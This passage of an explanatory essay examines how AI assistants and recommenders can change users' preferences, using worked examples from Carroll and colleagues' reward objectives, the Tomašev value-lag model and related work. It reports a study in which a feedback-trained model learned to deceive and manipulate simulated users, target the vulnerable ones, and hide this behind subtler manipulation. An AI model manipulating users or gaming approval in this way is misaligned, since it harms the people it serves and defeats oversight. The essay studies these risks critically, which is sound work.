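In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to or stays in his original state of mind.

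| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob now wants the assistant never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want the assistant always to show it to him, even if he later stopped being one. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

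Suppose the assistant scores each step by Bob's θ at that step. The first conspiracy theory then scores −100, and each later one scores +100.

| Number of steps | Total if the assistant always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

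Like Ana's weighted averages, this result depends on a common scale. If we divide the conspiracy theorist's scores by 20, influencing Bob is never worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues accept that adding up different selves' scores assumes the scores are comparable. They also consider the reply that Bob's objection should grow with the number of steps, since he has more to lose. But then the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep raising them indefinitely.

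Scoring every step by the initial θ seems safer, but the result depends on Bob's state of mind when the assistant learns his preferences. If he is still in his original state, the assistant leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow drifts out of that outlook, the assistant will bring him back to it over his new objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not help, since by then he might just repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

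Scoring each step by the self a person has at that step can even overrule a preference that all her selves share. Suppose a woman initially gives the assistant's inaction 5 and its interference 0. Interference changes her state of mind, so that she then gives inaction 25 and interference 20. She prefers inaction in both states. Over three steps, though, inaction earns 15, while interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should respect her shared preference for inaction. Anyone who accepts Bykvist's account of prudence, which compares only how much she would like each life while leading it, would disagree.

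### The writer's curse

Carroll and colleagues show that an assistant may change a person's preferences even if it ignores the preferences the person will have later. In their example, which they adapt from Parfit and call the "writer's curse", Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and give each further step of that life a score of −10.

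If we score every step by Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as the model runs. Giving him what he wants changes what he wants, even though the assistant isn't aiming for that. The −10 could be −1,000, so serving someone's initial preferences can lead to an outcome that is arbitrarily bad by his later ones.

Scoring everything by Derek's final preferences gives an odder result. The best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and stop, because he then recovers his old ambition and looks back on his years as a poet with approval.

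### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score of step t under θ, and H is the number of steps. The assistant maximises the expected value of the formula.

| Objective | Formula | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ) | Each self lives through its own moment, so it should judge that moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist once there are three steps |
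| Final reward | Σₜ R(t; θ_H) | People judge better in hindsight | Turns Bob into one even with a single step, because the changed Bob approves |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(t; θ₀) | If later preferences don't count, the assistant gains nothing by changing them | Locks people in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(t; θ) | People should develop as they would have without the assistant | Can't help anyone do better than that, and still makes Derek a poet |
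| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ), using only policies that leave the probabilities of all sequences of θ as they are under inaction | Without influence, real-time scoring is harmless | Often leaves little for the assistant to do |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ), one step at a time | An assistant that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Still allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the assistant less capable |
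| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(t; θ*) | If one set of preferences is the right one, use it | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| Unanimous improvement, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD | Every reachable θ rates the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy is better for one θ and worse for none | The assistant should leave no self worse off than if it didn't exist | Often permits only inaction |

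Existing training methods roughly match some of these. A recommender system that learns from clicks is scored by users' preferences at the time they click, which is close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished responses, which resembles final reward if a response has already swayed the person judging it. Developers who learn a model of someone's preferences once and then optimise for it over long conversations are using something like initial reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, with the extrapolated person supplying θ*.

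None of the eight is a weighted average of the kind Pettigrew recommends. Suppose we use one that gives initial Bob a weight of *w* and the Bob of each moment the rest. Over many steps, showing conspiracy theories then scores about 100 − 200*w* per step, while doing nothing scores 10. If *w* is at least 0.45, the assistant should leave Bob alone however long the horizon. That seems sensible for Bob, but Diana, the tired woman whose assistant can nudge her into exercising, has the same scores, so the same weights imply that her assistant should leave her alone too.

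### Why the horizon is no cure

Real-time scoring went wrong for Bob only from the third step, which may seem a reason to keep horizons short. A theorem gives this idea some support. It covers cases with two possible θs and no chance events, in which the assistant can move the person from the first θ to the second but never back. If, after the change, some policy earns a higher average score per step than any policy that leaves her unchanged, then with a long enough horizon every best policy under real-time scoring changes her.

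The proof works because changing her loses a fixed number of points, while the gain grows with every step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then gains a tenth of a point per step, it makes up the loss after 10,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies. The theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad, and it would apply equally to a tutor who gets a bored pupil to love mathematics.

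A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because users give it a higher score today. Users then become disillusioned with the recommendations and their scores fall, but the recommender's objective doesn't include those later scores. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could also lead a recommender to make people addicted because doing so raises its total score.

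So a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps, and gives later gains more time to make up for early losses. But it also brings delayed harms into the total. Together, these effects can make the best choice switch back and forth as the horizon grows. In one case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is impossible with one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, best with six to fifteen, and not worthwhile with sixteen or more. In another, influence is best whenever the number of steps is odd.

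It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender that seems myopic because it picks one video at a time can still approach the policy that is best for whole sessions. This can happen if it picks whichever video has the longest predicted viewing session and the developers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, because the length of a session also depends on the later videos.

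### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, unanimous improvement. They don't want to forbid all influence, because tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change people for the better. The rule scores the entire course of events under each policy, using every reachable set of preferences θ, and compares each total with the total for inaction. If inaction scores higher under any θ, the rule discards the policy. It then discards any remaining policy if another scores higher under at least one θ and no lower under the rest.

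The rule needs no common scale because it compares totals only within each θ. We can multiply the conspiracy theorist's scores by any positive number without changing the result. The rule also doesn't require anyone to say which preference changes are legitimate.

The rule does sometimes permit the assistant to act. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But Taylor would rank staying undecided last in all three situations, whether undecided, a cook or a teacher. The rule therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career, though it doesn't determine which.

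In most of the other examples, one of the person's selves objects. Bob's current self rejects the conspiracy theories, so the assistant must do nothing, which seems right. Diana's tired self rejects the nudge, so the assistant must do nothing there too. Derek's later self vetoes his career as a poet.

Ana's table shows how much the rule's verdict depends on what would happen without the assistant. If she would stay childless, the assistant may not encourage her to have a child, because her present self prefers childlessness. But suppose she would otherwise give in to her family and have a child, and she asks the assistant to help her resist. The rule forbids it to help, because the mother she might become would prefer having the child. Ana's request can't outweigh that objection, even though the mother would never exist if the assistant helped.

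The number of vetoes also grows with the assistant's power. If the assistant could make Ana adore sorting gravel, the version of her who adores it would count as reachable, even if the assistant never did so. The assistant then couldn't help Ana leave a job at a quarry, because that version of her would veto it.

The rule is sometimes too permissive. An example in the paper's appendix suggests that a policy can satisfy the rule and still leave the person feeling worse. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and aims for two. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he then drinks two. Each of his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one, so the rule allows this. Yet his own daily score falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious. The anxiety doesn't count against the policy under the rule,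 because each self is equally anxious however much he drinks. Carroll and colleagues describe their rule as harming no self by construction, and mark this case as hard to assess.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the rule, so in real settings the rule would probably recommend it often. Taylor's case shows that the rule need not lead to inaction, but the case depends on all of a person's selves disliking the status quo. Someone sliding into a gambling addiction has at least one possible self who wouldn't dislike it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. If no action available to an assistant would be welcome to all of a person's selves, they suggest asking whether anyone should build that assistant.

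### What the model leaves out

All the examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the scores themselves. This doesn't matter much for their main claim that none of the eight objectives is safe everywhere, since one plausible failure for each is enough to support it. But the examples can't show how often each objective would fail, so they give a designer little help in choosing the least bad one.

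The model also assumes that the assistant knows every θ and how acts change it. This strengthens the philosophical argument, since the disagreement between selves remains even with perfect knowledge, but it leaves a large gap for anyone building an assistant. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the pattern of change from many people, on the assumption that two people in the same state of mind would change in the same way. Studies of values over time give some reason to doubt this, because age, gender and generation explain so little of how individuals differ. A full description of someone's state of mind might explain more, but no such description is available.

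It is often unclear what counts as inaction. In the clickbait example, the baseline is ordinary news rather than an empty screen, a choice that Carroll and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. If users were already getting clickbait from somewhere else, switching them to news would count as the influence. Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and the rule of unanimous improvement all depend on the baseline, so two designers who agree on one of these objectives could still build assistants that behave differently by choosing different baselines.

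Another difficulty is that θ covers a person's whole state of mind. If Giang stops wanting tickets because he has just been to the theatre, or because he believes a false review, θ may change even though his values haven't. Carroll and colleagues agree that calling such shifts changes of reward is odd, but they doubt that current methods can separate them from changes of preference. Kanwal and Tran's model has a separate variable for beliefs. It also separates the assistant's acts from the way its interface presents them, which the designers control. With this model, we can say that an assistant misled someone without changing her values, although Kanwal and Tran don't show how to measure the difference.

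Finally, the reward functions score what the assistant does, not the change from one θ to another, so Giang can't state directly that he would like to become less serious, and Charlie can't state that he would hate to become anxious. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score such changes. Charlie might then give a large penalty to being frightened into a habit and no penalty to being persuaded into it. That would fix his case, but people's views of their own changes can also change, so a designer would still have to decide which view counts.

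### Signs in trained systems

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that these problems will grow as people form lasting relationships with AI systems. Kirk and colleagues note that alignment research has usually treated a person's reward function as stable, defined in advance and independent of the AI, and that human preferences have none of these properties. A year of conversations with a companion chatbot may do a lot to shape what someone wants from it. Kirk and colleagues describe the resulting conflicts as dilemmas within one person, for instance between comfort now and well-being later. They add that there is surprisingly little empirical work on the subject, and that much of what researchers know about how people interact with computers comes from single sessions.

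Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how a real language model responds to an incentive to influence people. They trained a small model to earn approval from simulated users, and it learned to deceive and manipulate them when that raised its ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users from context and treated everyone else properly. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

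These results support the claim that training for approval can reward influence over whoever gives the approval. They provide less evidence of lasting changes in preference. The users were language models and the conversations had at most two turns, so the experiment measured only what won a good rating.

### When the assistant holds people back

Assistants could also affect people's values by slowing changes that would otherwise happen. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) studied this with a mathematical model and simulations of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. The "environment" is a moving point in the same space that represents the values that would serve people best in current conditions.

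At each step, four things move a person's values:

- random exploration;
- a pull towards the average of their neighbours in a social network;
- a pull towards the environment, as they learn what works;
- a pull of strength α towards the assistant's record of their values.

The assistant updates by moving its record a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values, so the record is always somewhat out of date. The person hands tasks to the assistant more often when the record is close to their own values, and the assistant does them according to the record. Utility is highest, at 1, when the values behind an action match the environment.

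For one person and a steadily moving environment, the person's values settle at a distance behind the environment of

(α + λ) / (λ × w) × v,

where w is the strength of learning from the environment and v is the environment's speed. With the default settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the model's equations give the following results.

| Pull towards recorded values (α) | Steps behind the environment | Utility | Steps to make up half the distance after a sudden shift |
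|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.99 | 14 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 | 0.98 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 0.87 | 80 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this simple case a stronger pull always increases the total error. They find the same pattern when they simulate the whole population in an environment that wanders at random. The lag depends on the ratio of α to λ, so an assistant that updates its record faster does less harm. With α and λ both at 0.5, the person is again only 40 steps behind.

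People in the model get little warning that they are falling behind, because the distance between their values and the assistant's record settles at v/λ, which is 0.02 here however strong the pull is. They keep using the assistant almost all the time while both fall further behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. If the environment also responds to what people value, as laws and institutions do, the assistants slow change across the whole society.

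In one simulation, the population's environment shifts sharply at step 30. People with α at 0.1 recover quickly, while those with α at 0.5 are still far from the new environment when the run ends at step 150. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but this "lock-in" is a long delay. On the default settings, the equations imply that a person with α at 0.5 has covered more than 60% of the distance by the end of the run and would eventually cover the rest if the environment stayed the same. Bob's lock-in was worse because his assistant would have worked to reverse any change.

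How we should read the result also depends on what α measures. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", arguing that people trust a well-aligned assistant more and so let it influence them more. In the equations, though, α is only how strongly the assistant pulls people towards their recorded values. An assistant could follow someone's wishes closely without pulling them this way, and then the theorem would be no reason to make it less faithful.

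The model's largest assumption is that the environment changes for the better. If a society became more cruel, people whose assistants held them to their old values would score badly in the model, though many of us would be glad of those assistants. Parfit's young Russian would also score badly for remaining a socialist among landowners. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish harmful from helpful change.

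They nevertheless read their theorem as support for Pettigrew, because an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to future selves. The connection is loose, because utility in this model measures how well someone's values fit the environment, regardless of what any of their selves would say about it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a person's values lag behind changes in her environment, the assistant should pull her less strongly toward the values it has on record and update that record faster. If it only weakens the pull, the record stays near her old values, and the assistant draws her back to them once the pull returns. Doing both works well in their simulation. A real assistant would first have to know which values suit current conditions and how far the person's values are from them, and they accept that it could only estimate this from indirect signs.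 If it judged this wrongly, it would weaken its support for her old values when she had good reason to keep them.
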